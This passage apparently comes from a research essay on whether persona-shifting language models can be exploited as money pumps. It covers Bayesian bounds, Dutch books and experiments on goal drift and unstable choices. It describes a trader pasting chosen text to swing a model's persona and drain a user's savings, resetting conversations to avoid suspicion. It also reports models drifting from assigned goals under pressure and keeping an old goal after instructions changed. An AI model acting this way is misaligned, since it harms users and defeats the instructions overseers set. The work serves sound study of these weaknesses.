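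*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them, on tasks such as naming a particular word of an answer before writing it. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. That might show self-knowledge, or the request for a prediction might have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly, which is how the researchers explain a similar effect inside Qwen3 32B.

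Earlier findings on whether models can predict their own behavior were also mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found several models fairly good at predicting their own outputs, but barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. A choice between personas could be similarly hard to predict. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when two small models were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, a model trained on the other's record did just as well as the one predicting itself.

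*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another objection, that a model could pass such tests by silently working out its answer and then describing it. That would be good enough for planning, since a sophisticated chooser needs only a correct forecast. But a long plan depends on messages the user has not written yet, so the model cannot work out its replies in advance.

A model's promise to follow a plan is not a reliable prediction that it will. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models committed strongly to following a policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the commitments were always strong, they couldn't be used to tell which runs would fail.

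Models tend to overestimate their chances of completing a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and that several frontier models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents judged their success less accurately after seeing a proposed solution than before starting.

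A model's stated estimate of its chance of success may differ from the forecast implied by its choices. But the two are probably related, because Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about which tasks to accept were roughly rational given their estimates. If so, current chat models are more likely to start plans they can't finish than to turn down plans they could finish.

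## Can a trader profit from the shifts?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that returns an agent to its starting point with less money. A model whose persona swings back and forth seems easy to exploit this way. Suppose an averaging system manages a user's savings, which start in shares (Y). A trader offers, for a fee, to swap the shares for a deposit account (X) or back again. Fees are measured on the common scale, so a fee of 1 cancels one unit of value.

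1. C has probability 0.8, so X is worth 8 and Y is worth 2. The system pays 1 to swap Y for X and counts itself 5 better off.
2. The trader adds text that is 16 times as probable under B. The probability of C falls to 0.2, X is now worth 2 and Y is worth 8, and the system pays 1 to swap back.
3. The trader adds text that is 16 times as probable under C, which restores the 0.8. The savings are in shares again, and the system has paid 2.

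The trader can now start another round. The trader could also charge more than 1, because the system would pay any fee below 6 for each swap. At fees just under that limit, the trader would take almost 12 per round.

The scheme needs a system that judges each offer on its merits without looking ahead and still has savings it can move. It also needs text that pushes the posterior in both directions. In real models one message might be enough to shift it, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest user message. But if the text is ordinary conversation and the model predicts it correctly, the trader has to wait for the posterior to swing on its own.

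### How often a calibrated posterior swings

By the model's own predictions, a calibrated posterior does not drift on average, so large swings in both directions are rare. The mathematician Joseph Doob showed how rare with his upcrossing inequality. If *U* is the number of times a calibrated probability climbs from *a* or below to *b* or above, then

$$E[U] \le \frac{a}{b-a}$$

Under the model's own probabilities, the expected number of climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in a conversation of any length is at most 0.2/0.6, or one third.

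*Doob's Upcrossing Lemma and Martingale Convergence*, a set of lecture notes, outlines the usual proof, in which an investor buys low and sells high in a fair game. Here the investor trades a ticket whose price always equals the probability of C, buying one whenever the price drops to 0.2 or below and selling it when the price reaches 0.8 or above. Each completed climb earns at least 0.6. The investor may end with one unsold ticket, which loses at most 0.2 because it cost at most 0.2 and its price cannot go below zero. The total profit is therefore at least 0.6*U* − 0.2. Nobody can expect to profit from trading at fair prices, so 0.6 × E[*U*] cannot exceed 0.2.

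One third overstates the trader's chances, because C's posterior probability starts at 0.8 and has to fall before it can climb. When C falls from 0.8 to 0.2, B rises from 0.2 to 0.8. B's probability must average 0.2, so it can reach 0.8 at most a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, C climbs back at most a quarter of the time. The probability of a complete round is therefore at most 1/16, and that of ten rounds is at most about one in a trillion.

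The limit on repeated swings holds wherever they occur. Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, discuss a result by Ernest Davis, who proved that the probability of *k* falls and *k* climbs, each by at least α, is no more than

$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\right)^{2k}$$

With α = 0.6, this is again (1/16)^*k*. Leike and Hutter also show that the expected number of such changes of mind, counting both directions, is at most 1/α, so a calibrated reader should expect at most ten swings of 0.1 or larger, even from an endless text.

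A patient trader would not wait for 0.2, though. With a fee of 1, the system swaps as soon as the other option is worth more than 1 extra, which happens when C drops below 0.45 or rises above 0.55. A sharper form of Doob's inequality, in the notes *Upcrossing Lemma, Doob's Inequality, and MGCT*, takes the starting point into account. For a probability that starts at *p*, above *a*, it gives

$$E[U] \le \frac{a\,(1-p)}{b-a}$$

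With *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.55, the limit is 0.9 rounds, which would earn 1.8 in fees. Lower fees bring more rounds but less money from each. For a fee *f*, the thresholds are 0.5 − *f*/20 and 0.5 + *f*/20, and the expected takings from complete rounds come to at most 2 − *f*/5. So no fee lets the trader expect more than 2 units from complete rounds, in a conversation of any length. (The first swap, and perhaps a last one that the system never reverses, come on top.)

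The top-persona rule has no such protection. A top-persona system changes its aims completely whenever the odds cross even, so it pays for a swap each time. Leike and Hutter prove that such crossings can go on forever. They studied a method that picks the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data, which amounts to picking the most probable one when the hypotheses start out equally probable. For data that never become fully predictable, they constructed a rival to the true hypothesis. With a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the odds between the two cross even endlessly, in ever smaller swings. A top-persona system would pay a fee at every crossing on such data, even though it updated perfectly. An averaging system would soon stop paying, because it values X and Y at about 5 each when the odds are nearly even. The rival hypothesis is contrived, and nobody has shown that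 two personas behave like this.

### Text chosen for its effect

The limits assume that text appears with the probabilities the model predicts. A trader can get around them by alternately pasting in bold and cautious text. The model assigns ten such rounds a probability of one in a trillion, but the trader can produce them in an afternoon. A trader can therefore pump an averaging system endlessly only by using text that the model attributes to the wrong source.

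A model that updates by Bayes' rule would soon assign a high probability to manipulation. Suppose it starts with a probability of one in a thousand that someone is choosing the text for its effect. Such a person produces a complete round almost every time, while honest text does so at most one time in 16, so each round multiplies the odds of manipulation by at least 16. After three rounds the odds are about 4 to 1. The model should then stop treating the text as evidence about the persona, which ends the pump after the model has lost about 6. The pump continues only if the model gives manipulation a probability of zero or fails to draw this conclusion.

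The trader can avoid suspicion by starting a new conversation for each round. Each new context starts at 0.8, so the trader no longer needs the cautious text. The model pays 1 for X, the trader pastes the bold text, the model pays 1 for Y, and the trader ends the conversation. The next morning the savings are still in shares, but the context that recorded the fees is gone. Doob's inequality does not protect the model here, because it covers one unbroken series of updates and the new context does not contain what the model read before.

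In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a book-length defence of expected-utility theory, a pump counts against an agent's rationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Someone who loses to a better-informed opponent may have reasoned perfectly well. By this standard, losing to the trader with secret texts is little evidence that the model is irrational, since it may only be uninformed.

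The trader could announce the scheme: "I will paste a bold passage, offer you a swap, then paste a cautious passage." A model that understands the announcement should treat both passages as uninformative and stay at 0.8. If it shifts anyway, ignorance of the scheme can't explain the shift, so an experiment on a real model would be more informative with the announcement than without it.

### Bets against a model that updates badly

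The classic argument for updating by Bayes' rule also uses a trader. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version spread over time, called a diachronic Dutch book, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It works against anyone who consistently updates by some other rule.

In the earlier signal example, the text s appears with probability 0.2 and should lower the probability of C from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose the model will in fact lower it only to 0.6, and the trader knows this. The trader arranges three bets, all at prices the model considers fair when it makes them:

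- Before the text arrives, the model sells the trader a ticket for 20 that pays 100 if C is the right persona. If s does not appear, the sale is cancelled.
- Also before the text arrives, the model pays 8 for a ticket that pays 40 if s appears.
- If s appears, the model buys back the ticket on C. It now gives C a probability of 0.6, so it pays 60.

| | s appears | s does not appear |
|---|---|---|
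| Ticket on C, sold for 20 and bought back for 60 | −40 | 0 |
| Ticket on s, bought for 8 | +32 | −8 |
| Total for the model | −8 | −8 |

The model loses 8 either way. If it had followed Bayes' rule, it would have bought back the ticket for 20, and the trader could not have guaranteed a profit. The model buys back the ticket on C before the ticket pays out, so nobody has to find out which persona is right. The Dutch book therefore works even if there is no fact about which persona is right, provided the model bets as if there were one.

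In the persona pump, X is like a ticket that pays 10 on the common scale if C is the right persona, and Y is like one that pays 10 if B is. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, prove when such tickets expose an agent to a sure loss. For an agent with a finite number of possible states, no pump exists if its starting probabilities are a weighted average of the probabilities it might later hold. If they are not, there is a trade that the agent would welcome now and would regard as a mistake later, whatever it learned.

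To rule out a trader's profit, the model's starting probability must equal the expected average of its later ones, not just lie between them. The model in the table starts with a probability of 0.8 for C, which will become 0.6 after s and 0.95 otherwise. It assigns s a probability of 0.2, so its later probability for C averages 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88. The trader profits from the gap between this average and the starting 0.8.

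The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises two doubts about how much a guaranteed loss proves. It raises them about the simpler version, in which all the bets happen at once, but both also apply here. The model can refuse to bet, and someone else could offer it the reverse of each of the trader's bets, which would guarantee it a gain of 8. The possible loss is better read as a sign that the model puts two different prices on the same ticket.

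A diachronic Dutch book can mislead even as a symptom. Such a book also supports the Reflection Principle, under which your present probabilities should match what you expect your later ones to be. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* holds that compelling counter-examples defeat this principle, so these books can lead us astray. For example, someone who knows that a few drinks will convince him he can drive safely should not be convinced of it now. His sober opinion is the sensible one, even though it leaves him open to a Dutch book. A model that correctly predicts that a mood-setting paragraph will shift it towards B is in the same position. The trader can profit from the gap between the model's earlier and later weights, but this doesn't show that the earlier ones were wrong.

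### Does foresight stop the pump?

Suppose the trader has announced one round to a model that is a sophisticated chooser. The model doesn't treat the bold text as evidence but predicts that its weights will shift anyway. If it bought X now, it would swap back later and end with the shares, having paid 2. It therefore declines, keeping the shares and paying nothing.

A calibrated model could never be certain that the next passage would move C to 0.2, because if it were, C would already be 0.2. Foreseeing a shift is a defence for models that know they update badly, or whose tastes change without evidence.

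The trader has a better scheme against a model that foresees its own shifts. Suppose the savings start in the deposit account, which the model values at 8. The trader says, "I am about to paste the bold passage and offer you the shares for 1. Or you can pay me now to leave." If the trader stays, the model will end up with the shares minus the fee, worth 2 − 1 = 1 by its present weights. If it pays the trader to leave, it keeps the deposit account. A model that predicts its own behavior more accurately will pay more readily. It will pay up to 7 to keep an account that it could have kept for nothing by turning down the later offer.

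Philosophers have developed schemes of this kind against agents with fixed but circular preferences. In Gustafsson's example, an academic prefers a full professorship to an associate one, an associate professorship to an assistant one, and an assistant professorship, which pays best, to a full one. A dean with three contracts can charge the academic $20 for each swap until they are back in the post they started with. This version fails if the academic foresees the last swap, because they will then refuse an earlier one.

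Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, designed a money pump that works even against someone who reasons backwards from the last offer. It requires an exploiter who keeps making offers after a refusal. Critics pointed out that reasoning backwards assumes the agent would still choose rationally, and expect to go on doing so, after a move that only an irrational agent would have made. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoided this assumption with a pump in which every choice supported by backward reasoning ends the trading.

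Gustafsson's book uses an "Upfront Money Pump" with this property. With the dean's contracts, it works as follows. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the academic accepts one:

1. Pay a small sum and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate post.
3. Take the assistant post.

An academic who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship for free. But the academic would accept the third offer, because they prefer the assistant post to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore make them an assistant, and they would rather be an associate, so they would accept that offer too. Refusing the first offer would then make them an associate, so an academic who looks ahead pays the small sum to keep the full professorship.

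A trader who charges a fee to go away can also take money from the sophisticated model. But Gustafsson's argument doesn't show that the model is irrational, because his agents keep the same preferences throughout. The academic pays because his preferences at a single time are circular. The model pays because it foresees wanting something else later, though its preferences at any one time aren't circular. Ulysses might pay for rope for the same reason, and most people think better of him for his foresight.

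### Does sticking to the plan stop it?

A resolute chooser doesn't need to bind itself in advance. It decides at the start to keep the deposit account, and it still refuses the swap after its weights have shifted. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of this approach in 1990. In the original money pump, a resolute chooser buys X for 1, keeps it and pays nothing more.

Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because it judges each action where it occurs and not the series as a whole. Gustafsson goes further. He distinguishes six ways of being resolute and argues that none of them answers the money-pump argument. Four of them bear most closely on personas:

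- **Choosing against one's preference.** The agent still wants to swap and refuses anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational.
- **Changing the preference.** Adopting the plan makes the agent want to keep to it. This stops the trader, but it concedes that the old preferences were the problem.
- **Losing the ability to deviate.** Gustafsson replies that people can still break their plans after making them. If the agent could really lock itself in, that would be an extra option at the start, and the trader's problem did not include it.
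- **Caring about the plan for its own sake.** He sees no reason to care. The grounds for adopting the plan may have gone, and having once adopted it is not a ground.

The second of these arises naturally in a language model that counts its own words as evidence. Suppose it writes two sentences committing to the deposit account, each three times as likely to come from C as from B. The odds of C rise from 4 to 36. The bold text then cuts them to 2.25, so C has a probability of 0.69 and the system keeps X. One such sentence would not have been enough. An averaging system should not count its own sentences as evidence, although doing so would protect it in this case.

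A resolute system must also be able to learn from evidence. When s is real evidence, the best plan at the start already includes switching to Y if s appears, as the consistency proof showed. A resolute system that had adopted that plan would rightly pay for the swap. It must refuse only the swaps that follow text containing no evidence. To do that, it has to tell evidence from pressure, and a system that could do so reliably would not have changed its weights in response to the trader's text. Resolute choice is most useful to a system that can recognise pressure but cannot help being moved by it.

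### Must an unexploitable system maximise utility?

AI safety researchers have often argued that capable systems will come to maximise expected utility, since otherwise someone could exploit them. Critics reply that no theorem proves this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they obey four axioms, but their theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, and these arguments need further assumptions.

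The critics focus on the completeness axiom, which says that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A system that prefers one option to another only when both C and B do can violate this axiom. It neither prefers X or Y nor is indifferent between them, so it has a gap in its preferences. If it were indifferent, a small bonus to X would make it prefer X, but B would still prefer Y if the value of X rose by 1.

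A trader can try to exploit the gap. The system might pay 1 to swap the shares (Y) for X, since it doesn't prefer Y to that, and might then pay 1 more to swap back. It would end up with the shares and 2 less, which both personas consider worse than the shares alone. Critics propose a simple policy to prevent this, under which the system never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the shares, it refuses to take them back at a loss. The policy never makes it act against a preference, because it has no preference between the two options it faces at that point. A system that follows this policy can't be drained of money through such trades, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility.

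Gustafsson considers a similar policy and asks what would be irrational about breaking it, since the reason for avoiding the costly shares seems to disappear once the free ones are out of reach. This is a fair question about rationality, but it matters less for predicting what capable systems will be like. For that, the critics need only show that a system could follow the policy without being worse off, and they do.

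The remedy will not work for the averaging system. After the bold text, the system has a definite preference for the shares at a total cost of 2 over the deposit account at a cost of 1. The policy would require it to act against that preference, which is a form of resolute choice and has the same difficulties.

### Who loses?

The persona in charge at the time approved each swap. In the simplest version, C is in charge when the system buys X, and B is in charge when it buys Y back. The table shows how each persona values the swaps in one round.

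| What the system holds | Worth to C | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, before any trade | 0 | 10 |
| Deposit account, after paying 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Shares, after paying 2 | −2 | 8 |

Each persona gains 9 from the swap it approves and loses 11 from the one it doesn't, so each round leaves both 2 worse off. C and B are like two managers who take turns running a company, one buying a subsidiary and the other selling it, while a bank collects a fee each time. Each manager's decision makes sense given his own preferences, but both would be better off if they agreed not to trade the subsidiary.

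The usual criticism of a money-pumped agent is that it acted badly by its own preferences. This applies better to the two personas together than to either one alone. Whether it applies to the model depends on whether the model is anything more than its personas. If the personas are only characters in a text, it is hard to see how a loss to C or B could matter in itself. But the money belongs to the user, who loses it whatever the model is.

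### Trades that the system accepts only sometimes

Under the sampling rule, a randomly drawn persona responds to each offer. Suppose first that the model draws again for every offer and does not treat its past trades as evidence. When C has probability 0.8, the model agrees to swap shares for the deposit account with probability 0.8. After the bold text, it agrees to swap back with the same probability.

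In a round that starts with the shares, the model pays both fees with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, one fee with probability 0.16 and nothing with probability 0.2. The expected loss is 1.44, compared with 2 under the averaging rule. The expected loss is slightly lower in later rounds because some begin with the savings still in the deposit account, leaving the model nothing to sell until the bold text arrives. Over many rounds, the model starts with the shares five times in six, and the average loss settles at 4/3 per round.

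But this trader doesn't need the text. With the posterior fixed at 0.8, a model that holds the shares accepts four in five offers to swap them for the deposit account, and a model that holds the deposit account accepts one in five offers to swap back. Swapping both ways takes 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 offers on average and costs the model 2, or 0.32 per offer. For a posterior *p*, the average loss per offer is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the personas are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Doob's inequality doesn't limit this loss, because the posterior never moves.

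A sampling system that treats its own trades as evidence is much harder to exploit. If only C would buy the deposit account, buying it shows that the speaker is C, and no later text can bring B back. The trader collects one fee at most. Real personas would be less predictable. Suppose each accepts a trade it likes with probability 0.9 and one it dislikes with probability 0.1. The model then buys the deposit account with probability 0.74, and the purchase multiplies the odds of C over B by nine, to 36. The bold text lowers those odds to 2.25, and the model swaps back with probability 0.35, compared with 0.74 for a model that ignores its own purchase. Counting its own trades as evidence cuts the chance of a complete first round from 55% to 26%, and the expected loss from 1.29 to 1.00.

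## What have tests of language models found?

A trader can use a model as a money pump only if the model's choices change during an episode and it acts on each change. Researchers have tested language models for parts of this behavior. Some gave a model many separate choices and checked whether a single set of preferences could explain them all. Others had a model manage a simulated portfolio for dozens of rounds and recorded whether it kept to its assigned goal.

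### Choices made one at a time

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. For example, one might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. The researchers asked every question in a fresh session and repeated each one with the portfolios' letters swapped.

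The method relies on a link between how a language model picks a token and how economists describe choice. The model gives each token *i* a score *u*ᵢ, called a logit, and samples it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where *τ* is the temperature. This is also the formula for a person who adds random noise of a particular kind to the value of each option and takes the highest total. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the gap between the scores for A and B as a measure of how strongly the model prefers one portfolio. They read the scores directly from seven open-weight models and estimated the preferences of five commercial ones, mostly from repeated answers.

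All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. All were averse to risk, though the degree varied almost fourfold. Their preferences were mostly transitive, meaning a model that preferred *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* usually also preferred *a* to *c*. Eleven models did so in at least 95.7% of applicable triples, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. The wording of the question made some difference, and one rephrasing lowered Qwen 3 8B's score from 95.7% to 90.1%.

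The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. When A and B were the same portfolio, Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite picked the same letter almost every time. Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On an index where 1 means no effect, the models' scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a 17% change in the odds, down to 0.12 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change.

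The extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and could reverse the preference only when those two were nearly equal. The system that rescaled each persona's values to fit the available options would also react to an option it was never going to choose. But the models with the strongest habit of picking a particular letter tended to do worst on this test, so sensitivity to layout is at least as likely an explanation.

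Buchanan and Foster mention money pumps as a reason to test for transitivity. The high scores are weak evidence about shifting personas, because each question was asked in a new session and in almost the same words, so nothing in the design would have moved the persona posterior much. The scoring also counted only which option the model favoured, however narrowly, which can mislead if the model is a mixture of characters.

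### What a mixture of coherent personas can do

Suppose three personas are equally likely, and each has a perfectly transitive ranking of three options:

| Persona | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 3 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Under the sampling rule, the model picks *a* over *b* two thirds of the time, because personas 1 and 3 prefer *a*. It also picks *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. A test based only on majority choices would classify the model as intransitive, even though every persona is coherent.

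Such a circle cannot have all three shares above two thirds. Any mixture of personas with transitive rankings and no ties must satisfy

$$P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) - P(a \succ c) \le 1$$

where P(*a* ≻ *b*) is the probability of choosing *a* over *b*. To prove this, start with a single persona, for which every term is 0 or 1. If it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it must also prefer *a* to *c*, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at least one of the first two terms is 0, so the total is at most 1. An average of totals that are each at most 1 is also at most 1. In the example, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit.

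This is called a triangle inequality because it can be rewritten as P(*a* ≻ *b*) ≤ P(*a* ≻ *c*) + P(*c* ≻ *b*), which has the same form as the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together.

A majority test can also pass choices that no fixed mixture of transitive personas could produce. Suppose a model picks *a* over *b* 95% of the time, *b* over *c* 95% of the time, and *a* over *c* only 51% of the time. The majorities are transitive, but 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.51 = 1.39, and such a mixture cannot exceed 1. Either some persona is intransitive or the three questions brought out different mixtures of personas. The second possibility matters more for plans, because it would mean that a question alone can change the mixture. Transitivity scores based on majorities miss this kind of violation, which the underlying percentages could reveal.

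Random slips cannot break the inequality, because if each answer flips with the same small probability, the total moves towards 1/2 and stays below 1. A habit of choosing by position can break it. If a model always picks the first option and a researcher asks it about *a* or *b*, then *b* or *c*, then *c* or *a*, it will appear to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* every time, which gives a total of 2. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, much as Buchanan and Foster did, makes every share 1/2 and removes the false circular preference.

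A model with several personas and a model with one persona that chooses noisily can both satisfy the inequality, so satisfying it does not distinguish between them. Answers from separate sessions also do not show what would happen in a single conversation. If the first answer settled which of the three personas was speaking for the rest of the conversation, no trader could get the model to accept all three swaps, because each persona would refuse one of them.

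### Two prices for one claim

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) includes a theorem on how a mixture of characters can lose money to a trader. In its setup, two consistent authors each write half of a body of text. One always asserts a certain claim, the other always denies it, and their styles tend to differ. A perfect predictor trained on this text will use a question's style to infer which author is likely to answer it.

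Suppose the first author is 80% likely given one style and 20% likely given the other. The predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. If a ticket pays 1 when the claim is true, a trader can buy one for 0.2 in the second style, sell one for 0.8 in the first, and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind would not close this gap, because the predictor is already right about how likely each author is in each style.

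Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about the author, and so that the predictor has made no mistake, but replies that an assistant user's phrasing is no evidence about the claim itself. The theorem therefore shows a conflict between simulating authors well and giving an assistant stable opinions. The same issue arises when asking whether a persona posterior tracks a fact worth deferring to.

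Dragonevskiy looked for gaps between the probabilities that four small models gave the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The profit per unit staked is half the gap between the two probabilities.

| Model | Average guaranteed profit | Share of claims with profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.064 | 13.3% |
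| SmolLM3 3B | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but less coherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, where its confidence in the facts was lower.

These figures come from an analysis that Dragonevskiy added after the planned one. The planned measure, the typical loss within a single format, was below the threshold of 0.05 for every model, so the incoherence was negligible by the experiment's own criterion. The work has not been peer reviewed. The gaps fit the theorem, but a model might have learned more in one language than in the other, without inferring different authors.

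A model can also get a low score by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, which leaves a trader no way to profit but is uninformative. In one training experiment, half of the runs drifted into uninformative answers like these or into confident answers with little connection to the truth. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities mostly prevented this. The average profit across formats then fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for a model trained only on the task, with no loss of accuracy on factual questions.

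Each bet in the experiment was calculated from separate prompts, and no model traded during a conversation. A trader would need at least two conversations with the same model to collect these profits.

### Choices that miss a deadline

A planner has to take account of when each option delivers its benefit. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used 960 investment prompts to test whether a language model does this. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When a prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 option could pay in time.

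When given a deadline, Qwen3 4B, the most closely studied model, chose the option that would arrive too late between 47% and 53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Without a deadline, its preference held steady when the order changed. An experimenter who gave this model a deadline and then checked whether it kept to a plan could therefore record many broken plans without any change of persona.

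Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose the option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that language models discount future rewards several times less steeply than people do. This patience does not make the models dynamically consistent, because Strotz showed that consistency depends on the shape of the discount curve, not its steepness. Step-by-step reasoning made the 4B model less patient and an 8B model more patient. The researchers used a single prompt for each choice and left conversations with several turns to future work.

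### Keeping to an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied longer episodes. They made each model the portfolio manager of an imaginary firm and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then bought and sold shares over 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that encouraged the opposite goal, in this case profit. None of these messages directly ordered the model to change its goal.

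The researchers called departures from the original instructions goal drift. They measured how far the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks fell under pressure, compared with a run without pressure. A model that invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. The researchers repeated each setting 20 times.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) showed some drift. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply told them to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. Calling the goal the model's "one and only goal" and telling it to ignore the other consideration reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

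In another version, the models had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues link drift to a growing tendency to copy patterns in the context. But some of the drift may have been legitimate learning. For example, a shareholder email complaining about poor returns could be evidence of what the firm wants, even if the instructions have not changed.

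Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none of these drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then replaced the first 30 quarters with the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let each newer model continue for ten more. They scored the current portfolio as

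$$\text{drift} = \frac12 - \frac12 \times \frac{\text{suitable holdings} - \text{unsuitable holdings}}{\text{total budget}}$$

so that 0 means complete adherence and 1 means complete drift.

When given GPT-4o mini's record in their contexts, Qwen3 235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini continued its drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably.

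The persona account predicts this kind of result. A model that reads 30 quarters of its apparent past behaviour has strong evidence that it is the kind of manager who gives in to pressure. But the borrowed record also gave it a portfolio of unsuitable stocks, a long series of persuasive messages and a pattern of purchases to copy. In a related test, models put each new quarter's budget into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, which suggests they neglected part of the task rather than adopted a new aim. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently when the instructions mentioned existing holdings and fell short of it when they did not.

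A different experiment by Menon and colleagues shows that a model can fail by sticking to a goal after its instructions change. They had a model maximise profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions, leaving the rest of the conversation as it was. Qwen3 235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

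Models that followed their original instructions over a user's contradictory order were not reliably better at resisting drift. Qwen3 235B scored just below the two GPT-5 models on this test but drifted in several other settings. The Gemini models and the non-reasoning version of Claude usually followed the user's order but drifted less than Qwen in those settings.

### Keeping a secret choice

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, tested whether models keep to a choice they have not written down. The researchers asked a model to choose secretly from ten numbers or ten objects, and had a second model question it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had chosen. The original continued without this question, so checking the choice could not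 influence later answers.

The table shows how often the reported choice changed from one check to the next, as a percentage of turns.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | not tested | 23 | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 29 | 11 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38 | 54 | 38 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 71 | 12 | 33 |

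The choice changed at least once in nearly every conversation. GPT-4o's reported number changed on 43% of turns, but its answers never contradicted each other, so a transcript of an ordinary conversation would not have shown the changes. Luo and colleagues say the choice remained stable when they included it in the context, as one would expect if the written record served as a memory.

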